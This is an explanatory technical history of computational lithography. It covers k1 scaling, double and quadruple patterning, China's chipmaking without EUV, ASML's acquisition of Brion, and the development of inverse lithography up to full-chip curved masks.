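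The program did not remove the need for double patterning. Electronic Design's *IBM and Mentor Graphics Team Up On 22-nm Computational Lithography* reported that the partners would still use it because they had the same scanners at 22 nanometers as at 32, and that they hoped the optimized source would widen the process window. Melville and colleagues later wrote that the industry had begun to combine double patterning with intensive optimization. IBM used its 22-nanometer process to make the POWER8 server processors, which it began selling in 2014, and transferred its chip factories to GlobalFoundries in 2015. The name "computational scaling" faded, but source-mask optimization became an ordinary tool that other companies sold and used.

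### How much of the shrinking came from k1

The resolution formula gives a rough estimate of how much mask calculation could have contributed over the whole period. Light of 436 nanometers, a lens with an NA of 0.35 and a k1 of 0.8 give a half-pitch of about 1,000 nanometers, typical of the early 1980s. Light of 193 nanometers, an NA of 1.35 and a k1 of 0.28 give about 40 nanometers, which is 25 times smaller. Because the three factors multiply, their logarithms add, and each factor can be assigned a share of the total reduction.

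| Change | From | To | Factor | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 436 nm | 193 nm | 2.3 | 25% |
| Lens in air (NA) | 0.35 | 0.93 | 2.7 | 30% |
| Water immersion (NA) | 0.93 | 1.35 | 1.5 | 12% |
| k1 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 2.9 | 33% |

Both ends of the comparison are realistic. GCA's DSW 4800 of 1978, the first commercial machine of its type, printed features of about 1,250 nanometers with 436-nanometer light and an NA of 0.28, which also corresponds to a k1 of 0.8. For the other end, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown of a recent chip by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports several wiring layers at pitches of 80 to 82 nanometers. According to the teardown, chipmakers design such layers to sit at the limit of a single exposure. With an NA of 1.35, those pitches correspond to a k1 of 0.28 to 0.29. Any starting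 k1 between 0.7 and 1.0 would keep k1's share between 30 and 37 percent.

Mask and source calculation therefore accounts for at most a third of the shrinking, and probably much less. Better resists, tilted light and phase-shifting masks also lowered k1, and much of the fall came before there was much software. At the 350-nanometer generation, when correction became pressing, a typical scanner used 365-nanometer light and had an NA of about 0.57, which puts k1 near 0.55. From there k1 fell by a factor of 2, to 0.28, which is about a fifth of the total shrinking.

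Nobody can divide that fifth fairly between software and everything else. The Delphi project, for example, would have lost most of its gain without either its phase-shifting mask or its calculated corrections. The estimate also leaves out what computers did elsewhere, such as in designing the lenses, whose contribution is counted under NA.

### Printing a layer in several passes

At a k1 of 0.28, even perfect software could have shrunk the half-pitch by only another 11 percent, from 40 nanometers to 36. A new generation usually required more than twice that reduction. Chipmakers still shrank their wiring to a half-pitch of 20 nanometers in the first 7-nanometer processes by forming a single layer from several coarser patterns.

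The first method divides the shapes between two masks, so that neighbors too close to print together go on different ones. The factory prints and etches the first set, coats the wafer again and prints the second set in the gaps. Each exposure therefore prints at twice the final pitch. De Bisschop illustrates this with a wiring layer for a 20-nanometer node, in which software corrects each mask separately and gives each its own assist features.

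Software also decides which shapes go on which mask. This is the same two-color problem as assigning phases on a phase-shifting mask, except that here the conflicts are between shapes too close to print in one exposure. Where two masks are not enough, the program can sometimes cut a long shape in two and assign the parts to different masks, with a small overlap. Otherwise the designer has to move a shape or the factory has to pay for a third mask. No known method for dividing shapes among three masks is fast for every layout, so programs rely on approximations.

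Software makes the extra exposure usable by dividing the billions of shapes on a modern chip between masks, which nobody could do by hand, but it does not reduce the work on the wafer. The second mask's pattern must also align accurately with the first. If it is 3 nanometers off, the gap on one side of each line narrows by 3 nanometers and the gap on the other side widens by the same amount. This error differs from wafer to wafer, so correcting the mask shapes cannot fix it, and the scanner and its software had to control it instead.

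The second method, self-aligned double patterning, doubles the lines with a single mask. The factory prints a set of temporary lines, coats them with a thin film and etches the film away from every horizontal surface, leaving it only on the side walls. Removing the temporary lines leaves two thin walls for each of them, at half the original pitch. Repeating the coating and etching, which is called quadruple patterning, divides the original pitch by four. A single exposure can print a half-pitch of about 40 nanometers, so double patterning reaches about 20 and quadruple patterning about 10. The distance between the two walls depends on the width of the temporary line and the thickness of the film, not on how well two masks line up. However, the process produces parallel lines, and the factory needs further masks to cut them into separate wires.

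The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan names the added processing steps and masks as the main drawback of double patterning. Computing does little to reduce their cost. A factory pays for extra film deposition, etching and inspection on every wafer, and each step takes time and can introduce defects.

### Advanced chips without EUV in China

Chinese chipmakers are testing how far 193-nanometer immersion can go, because export controls have kept EUV scanners out of China. SMIC, the country's largest contract manufacturer, was shipping 7-nanometer-class chips by 2022. Huawei, which lost access to TSMC in 2020, returned to making its own phone processors in 2023 with an improved SMIC process, N+2. TechInsights took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 processor and found that it uses the next version, N+3 (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025). Huawei has shipped more than 100 million devices with its own Kirin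 chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026).

In their teardown, Ahmad and Wagner measured the finest wires on N+3 at a pitch of 32.5 nanometers. The half-pitch is about 16 nanometers, less than half the single-exposure limit, and printing it in one exposure would require a k1 of 0.11. SMIC appears to use quadruple patterning instead. For the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors, Ahmad and Wagner infer that it prints lines at a pitch of 128 nanometers, then halves the pitch twice using only deposition and etching. The exposure has a k1 of about 0.45, so it is no harder than printing 180-nanometer features with 248-nanometer light, as chipmakers did in 1999.

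SMIC's N+3 process holds 113 million transistors per square millimeter, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, which was introduced in 2020 and uses some EUV. SMIC achieved this density partly with finer lines and partly by planning design and process together, placing contacts directly over the transistors and narrowing the gaps between circuit cells. TechInsights nevertheless found N+3 significantly less dense than the 5-nanometer processes of TSMC and Samsung. Density also does not ensure efficiency. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison, Apple's low-power core is 20 percent faster at integer arithmetic than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. They attribute the gap to both the process and Huawei's designs.

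No reliable yield figures are public. Evertiq, citing the Financial Times, reported an estimate from early 2024 that SMIC's 7-nanometer yield could be less than a third of TSMC's and that its prices for 7- and 5-nanometer production would be 50 percent higher. If those prices are per wafer, as is usual, each working 7-nanometer chip would cost a customer at least 4.5 times as much as one from TSMC. Later rumors are far more favorable. Sohail reports a tipster's claim in *SMIC's Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range*, but says that others dispute it.

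Yield matters more for large chips, because a single defect can ruin one. If defects fall at random, the fraction of good chips is

yield = exp(−defects per unit area × chip area)

In a hypothetical case from the research group Epoch AI, a phone chip of 137 square millimeters has a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect density, a chip of 400 square millimeters would have a yield of about 35 percent, and one of 800 square millimeters, about the largest that a scanner can print, would have a yield of 12 percent. Huawei's newest AI processor uses two pieces of silicon of about 400 square millimeters each, down from about 665 in its predecessor, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason. TechInsights predicts in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that low yields will keep N+3 from being viable for such chips. Huawei is making them on N+3 anyway, and it is now unclear how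 much it is willing to pay to do so.

Production at 7 nanometers is spreading in China. SemiAnalysis earlier estimated that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers and below in 2026. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* says that Hua Hong, a second manufacturer, expects to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of the year. A Chinese-built immersion scanner has also reportedly entered mass production, according to DIGITIMES's *Shanghai rises as China's lithography hub* (2026).

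Further shrinking will be harder. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process, N+4, could match the density TSMC reached with EUV in 2020, but more of its wiring layers would need quadruple patterning. Experts interviewed in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) doubt that going further without EUV would make economic sense.

China is an imperfect test because American rules have also cut Huawei off from the leading design software, and its own tools may be weaker. But TSMC had the best software available and still needed double patterning for its first 7-nanometer process. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026) reports that Huawei executive Richard Yu acknowledged in October 2026 that EUV remains essential for advanced chips. Huawei is now trying to increase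 density by splitting a circuit between two layers of silicon and bonding them face to face. It reports that this raised the number of transistors per square millimeter of its 2026 phone chip by 54 percent, counting the transistors in both layers but the area of only one.

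## ASML's purchase of Brion: joining software to the scanner

In the early years of 193-nanometer light, chipmakers usually bought scanners from one company and mask-correction software from another. The software company had to model a scanner that only its maker knew in detail. In 2007 ASML, by then the largest maker of scanners, combined the two by buying Brion Technologies, a small Californian company that simulated how masks would print.

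### Fast simulation on special hardware

Brion started in 2002 and sold Tachyon, which combined software with its own accelerated hardware. Chipmakers used it for optical proximity correction and, more often, for verification, which checks a corrected mask by simulation before it is made.

In the Brion patent *System and method for lithography simulation*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2006) explain that this needed special hardware because even the fast programs with fitted models often took tens of hours to many days to simulate a full chip. Brion divided the work between two kinds of processor. An ordinary processor turns the layout, a list of polygons, into a grayscale picture of the mask, because handling polygons involves many special cases. The later steps repeat the same arithmetic on every pixel, so Brion gave them to field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits an engineer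 can configure for one task.

The pixels can be surprisingly large. Because the lens passes only limited detail, the brightness on the wafer contains no spatial frequency above 2 × NA / wavelength. Sampling at twice that frequency captures the brightness completely, which gives

pixel width = wavelength / (4 × NA)

For 193-nanometer light and an NA of 0.65, each pixel is 74 nanometers wide, and a square centimeter of chip needs about 18 billion of them. The program can still place a printed edge to within a small fraction of a pixel, because the samples determine the brightness everywhere between them. The formula for pixel width is also the resolution limit at a k1 of 0.25, so a pixel is as wide as the narrowest line in the densest pattern the scanner can print.

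Ye and colleagues estimated that each accelerator did the work of roughly 25 Intel Xeon server processors. *FPGA-Based Hardware Acceleration of Lithographic Aerial Image Simulation* (Cong and Zou, 2009) cites a similar figure from Brion, a 20-fold speedup for a unit with two processors and four FPGAs. Electronic Design's *Computational Lithography Platform Points Toward 45 And 32 nm* (2007) reports that Brion released a second generation of Tachyon in early 2007, in which one rack replaced four first-generation racks.

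### The price and the reasons

ASML announced on December 19, 2006, that it would buy Brion for $270 million in cash, or about €203 million (ASML 2006), and completed the purchase on March 8, 2007 (ASML 2007). Brion had raised only about $28 million from venture investors, according to Buyouts Insider's *ASML To Buy Brion Tech for $270 Million*. The price was about half of the research and development spending that ASML reported for 2006 in its *Form 20-F*, a filing with American regulators.

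ASML's chief executive, Eric Meurice, said that customers would get new chips to market sooner, with better images and higher yield. In slides for investors, ASML (2006) argued that as features shrank, making better masks would require detailed knowledge of what happens inside the scanner and control of its settings. Factory measurements would check the predictions and help calibrate the models. Calculation would thus replace some physical trials, and ASML expected chipmakers to spend less on faulty masks as a result.

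The same slides gave shareholders three commercial reasons for the purchase: software for low-k1 printing was a fast-growing market, better software would speed up demand for leading-edge scanners, and the combination would "differentiate ASML systems". ASML already had a smaller business of this kind, MaskTools, which sold assist features and a program for optimizing the scanner and mask together. Brion had more than 120 employees, and its customers included eight of the ten largest chipmakers.

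### From lens errors to scanner settings

All the light from a point on the mask should reach the wafer in step, but in a real lens some of it arrives slightly early or late, depending on where it crossed the lens. These errors, called aberrations, can make two lines that are identical on the mask print at different widths. The shape of the light source also differs a little from the one the engineer asked for, and the scanner's maker measures both this difference and the aberrations.

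A simulation represents the lens errors as

P(f) = exp[2πi W(f) / wavelength]

Here f is a spatial frequency that the lens passes, which corresponds to a position in the lens, and W(f) is the distance by which light crossing there is out of step. For a perfect lens, W is zero and P is 1. Any software company can write this formula, but the company needs the scanner maker's measurements to fill in W for a particular machine.

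Ye and colleagues put the lens errors and the source shape into the function T in Hopkins's image formula. Because the program calculates T only once, modeling a real lens instead of a perfect one adds almost no computing time. The better data improve the prediction in a way that a faster processor would not have.

The program then simulates the chip again with slightly different values of focus, dose, NA or illumination, and calculates how much each printed width changes. The chip is most likely to fail where the widths change most. Ye and colleagues propose using the results to choose the scanner's settings and to direct inspection machines to the weak spots on the mask and wafer, so that engineers can inspect far fewer places.

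Calculated settings are useful only if the scanner can adopt them. ASML (2009) introduced FlexRay, a programmable illuminator, to work with Brion's program for source-mask optimization. According to ASML (2010), FlexRay uses thousands of individually adjustable mirrors to form any source shape within minutes. Engineers previously had to design and make a custom optical plate. ASML (2011) added FlexWave, which adjusts the light's phase across the lens. Software can use it to cancel part of the lens's error or offset focus shifts that the mask causes.

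Measurements of printed wafers then show where the predictions were wrong. An instrument called YieldStar shines light on printed patterns to measure their width, the angle of their side walls and their alignment with the layer below. Engineers use measurements like these to fit the resist model during development, and ASML's software uses measurements during production to return a drifting scanner to its reference state.

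ASML has sold this combination of simulation, adjustable scanners and measurement as "holistic lithography" since 2009. Hand's *ASML Finds Success With Holistic Lithography Package* attributes the package largely to the purchase of Brion and describes it as a way to get more from existing scanners and put off double patterning and EUV.

### Making scanners print alike

One documented gain is in matching scanners, a problem in every large factory. Two scanners of the same model have slightly different lenses and light sources, so a mask corrected for one may print less well on the other. A factory can reserve one scanner for each demanding product, but the scanner then stands idle when that product has no wafers ready. The factory can instead adjust the scanners until they print alike.

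In simplified form, the software looks for the adjustments a that minimize

Σi (di + Σj Sij aj)²

where di is the difference in printed width between the two scanners for pattern i, and Sij is how much that width changes for each unit of setting j. Suppose that dense lines print 2 nanometers too wide on the second scanner and an isolated line prints 1 nanometer too narrow. Raising the dose by 1 percent narrows both by 1 nanometer. A small change in the illumination narrows the dense lines by 1 nanometer and widens the isolated line by 2.

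| Pattern | Before | Best dose alone | Dose and illumination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense lines | 2 nm too wide | 1.5 nm too wide | matched |
| Isolated line | 1 nm too narrow | 1.5 nm too narrow | matched |

Adjusting the dose alone barely helps, because it moves both widths in the same direction. Adjusting the illumination as well removes the whole difference in this hypothetical case. A real chip has far more patterns than the scanner has settings, so some difference always remains, and the result depends on which patterns the engineers include.

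In December, ASML (2008) announced LithoTuner Pattern Matcher, software for this task, and reported improvements of 30 to 70 percent over existing matching methods. The basic version works on patterns the customer selects. A second version uses Brion's verification program to search the full chip for the patterns that most need matching, which nobody could do by measuring wafers. John Lin of TSMC said his company had used it to identify critical patterns specific to its products and had seen scanner performance improve.

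Lin gave no figure. The 30 to 70 percent figure comes from the seller, which gave it before the product went on sale and did not state the differences in nanometers. It is good evidence that combining simulation with scanner data worked, but weak evidence of how much the combination was worth. The benefit was mainly in production, where factories could use their scanners more fully.

### Private data and market power

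Others could approach Brion's speed without much difficulty. Cong and Zou, at the University of California, Los Angeles, achieved a 15-fold speedup on an FPGA with a design they wrote in C, an ordinary programming language. They also list two companies' efforts: Mentor Graphics was using the Cell processor, and Clear Shape had filed patents on using GPUs. Word and Zhang, at Mentor, considered such accelerators easy to add to a customer's existing computers.

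Speed still mattered because the calculations kept growing. Vogler (2008), in *Brion powers up to meet DPT challenges at 32nm-22nm*, reports that the next version of Tachyon moved more of the work onto faster FPGAs. ASML (2012) later introduced a program that used the most computationally demanding corrections only on the parts of a mask where they helped. But even a rival with faster processors would have had to infer the lens errors of a particular ASML scanner from printed wafers or get the data from ASML. Martin van den Brink, then ASML's head of technology, said that only ASML could combine the software with detailed knowledge of the scanner. He was promoting a product, but the claim is plausible for ASML's own machines.

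A more skeptical view is that Brion mainly helped ASML sell scanners and keep customers. By July 2010, ASML was selling every leading-edge scanner with at least one holistic product. This shows how closely ASML tied the products together, but doesn't measure how much customers gained from them. That year, ASML also released simulation software made for its own EUV scanners (ASML, 2010).

Brion may have been especially useful to ASML in Japan, the home of its main competitors, Nikon and Canon. ASML's Form 20-F describes Japan as a historically difficult market for foreign companies. Yet ASML (2008) reported in January that Brion had reached 80 percent penetration there in OPC verification, compared with a 50 percent share worldwide among the top 20 advanced chip producers. ASML (2009) announced that Toshiba would use Brion's software with ASML's adjustable illumination.

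However, the purchase does not explain how ASML came to lead the scanner market. Its share of scanner revenue had already risen from 57 to 61 percent in 2006, before it owned Brion, according to ASML (2007). Later data put the share at 63 percent in 2006 and 65 percent in 2007. Immersion scanners are a more likely cause of its lead, since ASML had shipped more than 70 of them by January 2008. ASML has no competitor in EUV, so it does not need software to win those orders, but it has continued to invest in the software. This suggests that combining the software with scanners has technical value, although ASML also earns money from the software.

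Both views are probably right, because the private data that improved the predictions also gave ASML an advantage that rivals could not easily copy. ASML may not have needed to own Brion for the technical gain, since an agreement to share lens data with an independent company might have produced much of the same benefit. No published comparison settles the question.

### ASML's software in 2026

In the *Strategic report* from its annual report for 2025, ASML describes its lithography systems as a hybrid of hardware and software, and says they could not print the smallest features without the software. Chipmakers use computational lithography mainly during development, to choose the scanner's settings and correct the masks. In production, control software analyzes measurements and calculates corrections for each exposure.

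The people who ran this business have also risen within the company. Jim Koonmen, once Brion's general manager, leads ASML's work with customers. Marco Pieters, who became chief technology officer in 2025, previously headed the applications business, which includes the software. ASML had sales of €32.7 billion in 2025 but does not report its earnings from computational lithography separately, so outsiders cannot tell how profitable the Brion purchase has been. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* lists the software among the areas in which ASML expanded its investment, within a research budget of €4.7 billion.

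ASML increasingly uses machine learning in its lithography models to make them more accurate and to reduce computing time and cost. In 2025 it improved its software for the newest EUV scanners, known as High NA, so that the software can optimize the light source, the mask and the lens adjustment together. ASML says machine learning helps make such methods fast and accurate enough, but gives no figures for its contribution.

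ASML also invested €1.3 billion in Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models, for a stake of about 11 percent. The investment was more than six times what ASML paid for Brion, without adjusting for inflation. ASML describes the partnership as a way to explore the use of AI in its products, research and operations. It has not yet reported any improvement in printing from the partnership.

Measurement is improving as well. ASML's newest electron-beam inspection machine scans a wafer with 25 beams and is ten times as fast as single-beam machines. It can reveal defects up to a month and a half earlier than electrical tests at the end of production. Faster simulation would not save that time. Chipmakers also continue to learn by printing wafers, and by the end of 2025 they had run more than 400,000 on High NA scanners, which ASML did not expect to support volume production until 2027.

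## Inverse lithography, from 1981 to full-chip use

The correction programs of the 1990s start from the drawn layout and shift its edges. Inverse lithography technology (ILT) starts from the pattern wanted on the wafer and searches for the mask that would print it best, even if that mask looks nothing like the drawing. Researchers first tried this in 1981, but no one calculated such a mask for a whole chip in a day or two until 2019.

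### Running the calculation backward

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Curvilinear Mask Technology for Integrated Circuit Lithography*, describe the problem as one of optimization. A forward model f predicts the wafer pattern that a mask m will print. The program looks for the mask that minimizes a cost, such as the squared difference between the prediction and the target t, added up over all points x on the wafer:

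cost = Σx (f(m)(x) − t(x))²

A program can't simply run f in reverse. Most targets have sharp corners, which no mask can print through a real lens, so they have no exact solution. Many different masks also print the same outline, because the lens blocks fine detail and the developed resist preserves only the edge of the bright area.

A mask with two pixels shows how the search works and how it can fail. Suppose a chipmaker wants two bright lines with a dark gap between them. Pixel a lies over the left line and pixel b over the right. A value of 1 means clear glass and 0 means opaque. A value of −1 means clear glass with the opposite phase, as on the phase-shifting masks of the Delphi project. Each pixel sends its full amplitude to its own line, a third of it to the gap and none to the other line. Brightness is the square of the amplitude, and the target is 1 on the lines and 0 in the gap,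 so

cost = (a² − 1)² + ((a + b)/3)⁴ + (b² − 1)²

The obvious starting mask has both pixels clear, which gives the gap a brightness of 0.44. The program then calculates the gradient, or how fast the cost changes with each pixel. The gradient is 0.395 for both, so lowering either pixel lowers the cost. A step of 0.1 times the gradient lowers both to 0.96, and further steps bring almost no improvement.

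| Pixels (a, b) | Left line | Gap | Right line | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.198 |
| 0.96, 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.180 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 1.012 |
| 1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The best mask has opposite phases, so the light from the two pixels cancels in the gap. Small steps from the clear mask never reach it, because one pixel would have to pass through 0, which would make its line vanish and raise the cost above 1. The search therefore stops at a local optimum, a mask that no small change improves. If it had started with b slightly below 0, it would have reached the best mask. That mask isn't unique, since −1, 1 prints the same image as 1, −1.

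Mask makers also cannot make a pixel with a value of 0.96, and rounding it to 1 loses the whole improvement. A mask with shades of gray is easier to optimize, but factories need masks with only clear and opaque areas.

A real mask has billions of pixels or more, and the program finds the gradient for all of them together. For an image formed by a single kernel with real values,

∂cost/∂mj = 4 Σi hij Ei (Ii − ti)

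where hij is the amplitude that mask pixel j sends to wafer point i, Ei is the total amplitude there, Ii is the brightness and ti is the target. In the example, only the gap has an error at the start, which gives 4 × 1/3 × 2/3 × 4/9, or 0.395. The program simulates the image, finds the error at every point and carries the errors back through the lens model to the mask. This takes about as long as another simulation or two, however many pixels there are. Testing the pixels one at a time would require a new calculation for each. As Cecil, Peng and colleagues, in *Advances in Inverse Lithography*, point out, neural networks learn by the same mathematics, under the name of backpropagation.

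Production programs add more terms to the function they minimize. They include images at several focus and dose settings, to favor masks with a wide process window, and penalize masks too complicated to make. They also shape the assist and main features together, whereas older programs fixed the assist features first. But better optimization doesn't correct errors in the fitted resist model, and unfamiliar mask shapes may expose errors that ordinary correction would not.

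### From flipped pixels to a processor layer

In 1981, Bahaa Saleh and Soheil Sayegh at the University of Wisconsin–Madison used a very simple search that started with a guess at the mask, flipped pixels at random and kept the changes that improved the image. In the early 1990s, Yong Liu and Avideh Zakhor at Berkeley applied standard optimization methods and their own "bacteria" algorithm to meet the rules of mask making. Zakhor also worked with Cobb on the much faster method of moving edges, which the industry adopted. According to Cecil and colleagues, the early inverse methods usually gave superb images but took too long to run or produced masks that nobody could make.

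Luminescent Technologies began developing a commercial version in 2003 and introduced it in 2005. One of its founders was the mathematician Stanley Osher, who had invented the level-set method with James Sethian in the 1980s. With this method, the program stores the mask as a landscape, with glass wherever the height is above zero and opaque film elsewhere. The program changes the height a little at every step. If a low area rises above zero, a new shape appears, and if the ground between two shapes rises above zero, they merge. Edge-moving programs can't create an assist feature, because they have no edge to move until another program has placed the feature.

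In Luminescent's tests with chipmakers, the benefit of ILT depended on the pattern. For contact holes in a 45-nanometer memory cell from the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, the calculated depth of focus rose from 120 to 200 nanometers, and printed wafers showed a similar trend. For dense, regular lines in the same kind of cell, ILT improved the line ends but hardly improved the depth of focus, because UMC had already tuned the light source to those lines. Chen and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Samsung and Luminescent in which simplified curved masks increased the depth of focus of contact holes by 20 to 100 percent, depending on their spacing.

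In 2007 Intel, which had paid for university research on the problem, instead divided the mask into square pixels about 100 nanometers wide, or 25 nanometers on the wafer, and allowed each pixel one of two phases. A full mask field of 104 by 132 millimeters holds about 1.4 trillion pixels. The finished mask was entirely transparent, with the pattern etched into the glass. Ordinary inspection machines couldn't detect the pattern, so Intel and Applied Materials, an equipment maker, inspected the image the mask would project.

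Intel used the mask to print the most complex wiring layer of a 65-nanometer processor, and the yield was comparable to that of its production wafers. This is strong evidence that a calculated mask could work in a real product, but weaker evidence of a benefit, since the existing method printed the layer about as well. The pixels were also coarse compared with the 1-nanometer grid on which engineers place edges, which limited the accuracy.

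### Why a whole chip took so long

The most detailed account of ILT's run times comes from Leo Pang, who named the method while at Luminescent. He now works for D2S, which sells the system that produced the 2019 result, so he has a stake in how ILT's history is told. In *Why the mask world is moving to curvilinear*, Pang also credits ILT with starting the industry's move to curved masks.

He estimated that calculating an ideal ILT mask took about ten times as long as ordinary OPC, and that the full process took about ten times as long as that calculation. If OPC took one day, a finished ILT mask would have taken more than three months.

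Much of the second factor of ten came from dividing the chip. Programs normally divide the layout among many processors, give each one a margin of neighboring shapes around its area, and join the results. This works for OPC because its masks stay close to the drawing, so two processors working on either side of a border produce nearly the same edges there. But ILT can create new shapes, and two processors can reach different local optima, so one may put an assist feature across the border where the other has none.

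Engineers had to optimize the mismatched borders again, which created new borders that could also fail to match. Because light spreads so far, the repaired areas were nearly as large as the original ones, so stitching could nearly double the run time. That leaves a factor of about five for the other steps, which included enforcing the mask rules, turning curves into rectangles, and optimizing the rectangles again because the conversion had changed the image.

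The machines that wrote masks made the rectangles necessary. A variable-shaped-beam writer exposes one rectangle or triangle at a time with an electron beam, so a smooth curve requires a staircase of tiny shots. A study by ASML's Brion and a partner estimated that writing one full-chip mask this way would take 95 hours. Larger steps took less time to write but, according to *GPU-Accelerated Inverse Lithography Towards High Quality Curvy Mask Generation* (2024), lost some of the optimization's benefit.

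By 2010 Luminescent, Intel and the startup Gauda had all shown full-chip results, but run times were still too long for routine use. Chipmakers used ILT mainly on hotspots, the few places on a chip that ordinary correction could not print reliably. Cecil and colleagues say it also suited memory arrays, which repeat one small pattern over a large area.

### The 2019 result

D2S bought Gauda in 2014 and redesigned the method and the computer. Its program works with the spatial frequencies of the mask instead of individual edges. This makes it easy to leave out detail too fine for the lens, and identical or symmetrical patterns automatically get matching corrections. The computer links many GPUs and ordinary processors so that they behave like one very large GPU and one very large processor. The program can optimize the whole chip at once, so there are no borders between sections to repair.

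The system calculated a full-chip curved mask in about 48 hours. Micron, a memory maker, had the mask written in about 12 hours and used it to print a contact layer on wafers at various focus and dose settings. Micron found that the process window, the range of settings that kept the contacts within 10 percent of their target width, was more than twice as large as with its own production OPC.

The comparison is good because Micron printed wafers and used its real production method as the baseline. But contact holes are the kind of pattern that gains most from ILT, so the window is unlikely to double on every layer. A better OPC program may also achieve some of the same gain, since optimizing over several focus and dose settings began with ILT but also works with edge-moving correction.

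### Did the algorithm only need faster computers?

Full-chip ILT needed more than faster computers. Run time was the main obstacle, and nobody could have processed a full chip on the computers of 1981. But the full ILT process was a hundred times slower than OPC, and the speed of a server GPU rose only about ninefold between 2011 and 2020. Mask correction already used up to tens of thousands of processor cores, so closing the gap with more of the same machines would have taken millions of cores.

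Gauda's earlier work is the most useful comparison. Gauda had already run ILT on GPUs, but with the chip cut into pieces, and it was still too slow, so moving the old process to GPUs was not enough. D2S had both faster GPUs and a new design, so comparing the two results doesn't show exactly how much each contributed.

The mask writers had to change too. A multibeam writer splits an electron beam into hundreds of thousands of smaller ones and switches each on or off as the mask moves underneath, building up the pattern from pixels. Curves and rectangles therefore take the same time to write. Chen and colleagues date the first trial multibeam writer, from the Austrian company IMS, to 2012 and its production model to 2016. NuFlare of Japan released a competing machine in 2017. Mask shops also needed these machines for EUV masks, which have denser patterns and use slower resists, so they had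 reason to buy them apart from ILT.

In 2020 D2S and Micron wrote curved masks on an older variable-shaped-beam machine. They let the shots overlap and chose them for their effect on the wafer instead of for matching the exact shape of the mask. On one test pattern, the number of shots fell from more than a million to fewer than 250,000, close to the 200,000 that OPC needed. Micron then printed 61 patterns at 63 combinations of focus and dose, and the process window was again about twice that of its production method. For contact layers printed with 193-nanometer light, better software could therefore replace the new mask writer, although the software arrived a few years after the machine.

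Demand also affected when full-chip ILT arrived. When Luminescent introduced its product, chipmakers were struggling to develop the 45-nanometer node without immersion. Immersion then widened the process window so much that most layers no longer needed ILT. If immersion had failed, chipmakers might have accepted longer run times or paid for better mask writers sooner. Full-chip ILT required cheaper computing, but its timing also depended on new machines, a redesigned method and the lack of an easier alternative.

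### Neural networks as a source of starting points

Developers now use neural networks to shorten the search. Some networks generate the first assist features, and ordinary optimization does the rest. Others produce a finished mask directly from the target, or have the equations of the lens built in.

*Pushing the Limits of Inverse Lithography with Generative Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2026) addresses the problem of local optima. Earlier networks learned to imitate the masks in a training set, many of which were poor. Yang, at NVIDIA, trained a network to propose several different masks for the same target. During training, a short ILT run refined each proposal, and the network received a higher reward when the refined mask placed its edges more accurately. It therefore learned to produce good starting points, which need not look like good masks. In use, the program refines a small batch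 of proposals and keeps the best. On a standard set of contest patterns, the method reduced edge placement error by more than 20 percent and ran three times as fast as the best conventional solver. The test used simplified optics and no wafers.

Using a network alone is riskier. Cecil and colleagues observe that error rates of a few percent are respectable in image recognition, while a single error in a billion can ruin a mask. If a mask has a billion shapes and a network gets 99.9999 percent of them right, a thousand are still wrong. It is also hard to predict which unfamiliar patterns a network will get wrong. Simulating its output can catch many of these errors, and further optimization can correct them, so a network can still save time as a first step.

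Nor does a realistic-looking mask necessarily satisfy the rules of mask making. Bellaard, Smets and colleagues (2026), in *A Morphological Approach to Inverse Lithography*, express the main rules geometrically. Every shape must be a union of discs of a certain minimum radius, and so must every gap. This rules out slivers, narrow gaps and sharp corners. The team, from Eindhoven University of Technology and ASML, turned the rules into a score that is zero only for a mask that obeys them, and added it to the cost:

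total cost = printing error + λ × rule violation

The weight λ sets how heavily a violation counts. A penalty works better here than a strict ban, because a mask with three shapes cannot change smoothly into one with four without breaking the rules on the way. Masks optimized with the penalty printed nearly as well in simulation as masks optimized without any rules.

### Use in production

Chen and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences find little reason to use curved masks at 14 nanometers and above, where ordinary masks already give a large enough process window. At the most advanced nodes, they recommend curved masks for contacts, line ends, bends in the wiring, and the cut masks used with double and quadruple patterning. Memory makers use curved masks for the dense grids of contacts in DRAM, computers' main working memory. For long parallel lines, the improvement doesn't justify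 the extra computing and data.

Curved shapes also tolerate some mask-making errors better. If a process enlarges every shape by 1 nanometer, a straight edge or gentle curve moves by 1 nanometer, but a right-angled corner moves by 1.4 nanometers, the diagonal of a 1-nanometer square. One study cited by Chen and colleagues found that smooth shapes reduced the magnification of mask errors on the wafer by about 28 percent.

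Curvilinear OPC provides part of ILT's benefit with less computation. It moves the control points of a curve, much as ordinary OPC moves straight fragments. On irregular DRAM contacts, it increased the depth of focus by more than 33 percent. Some programs use a quick ILT calculation to place the assist features and curvilinear OPC for the main shapes.

Full-chip use has spread more slowly than the 2019 result suggested. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key* (2025), Chan-Uk Jeon, formerly head of mask development at Samsung, said that chipmakers with their own mask shops already use curved ILT masks for hotspots, but that full-chip masks would take "a bit more time". On the same panel, the lithographer Harry Levinson expected curved ILT to become a practical necessity with High NA EUV scanners because their depth of focus is small.

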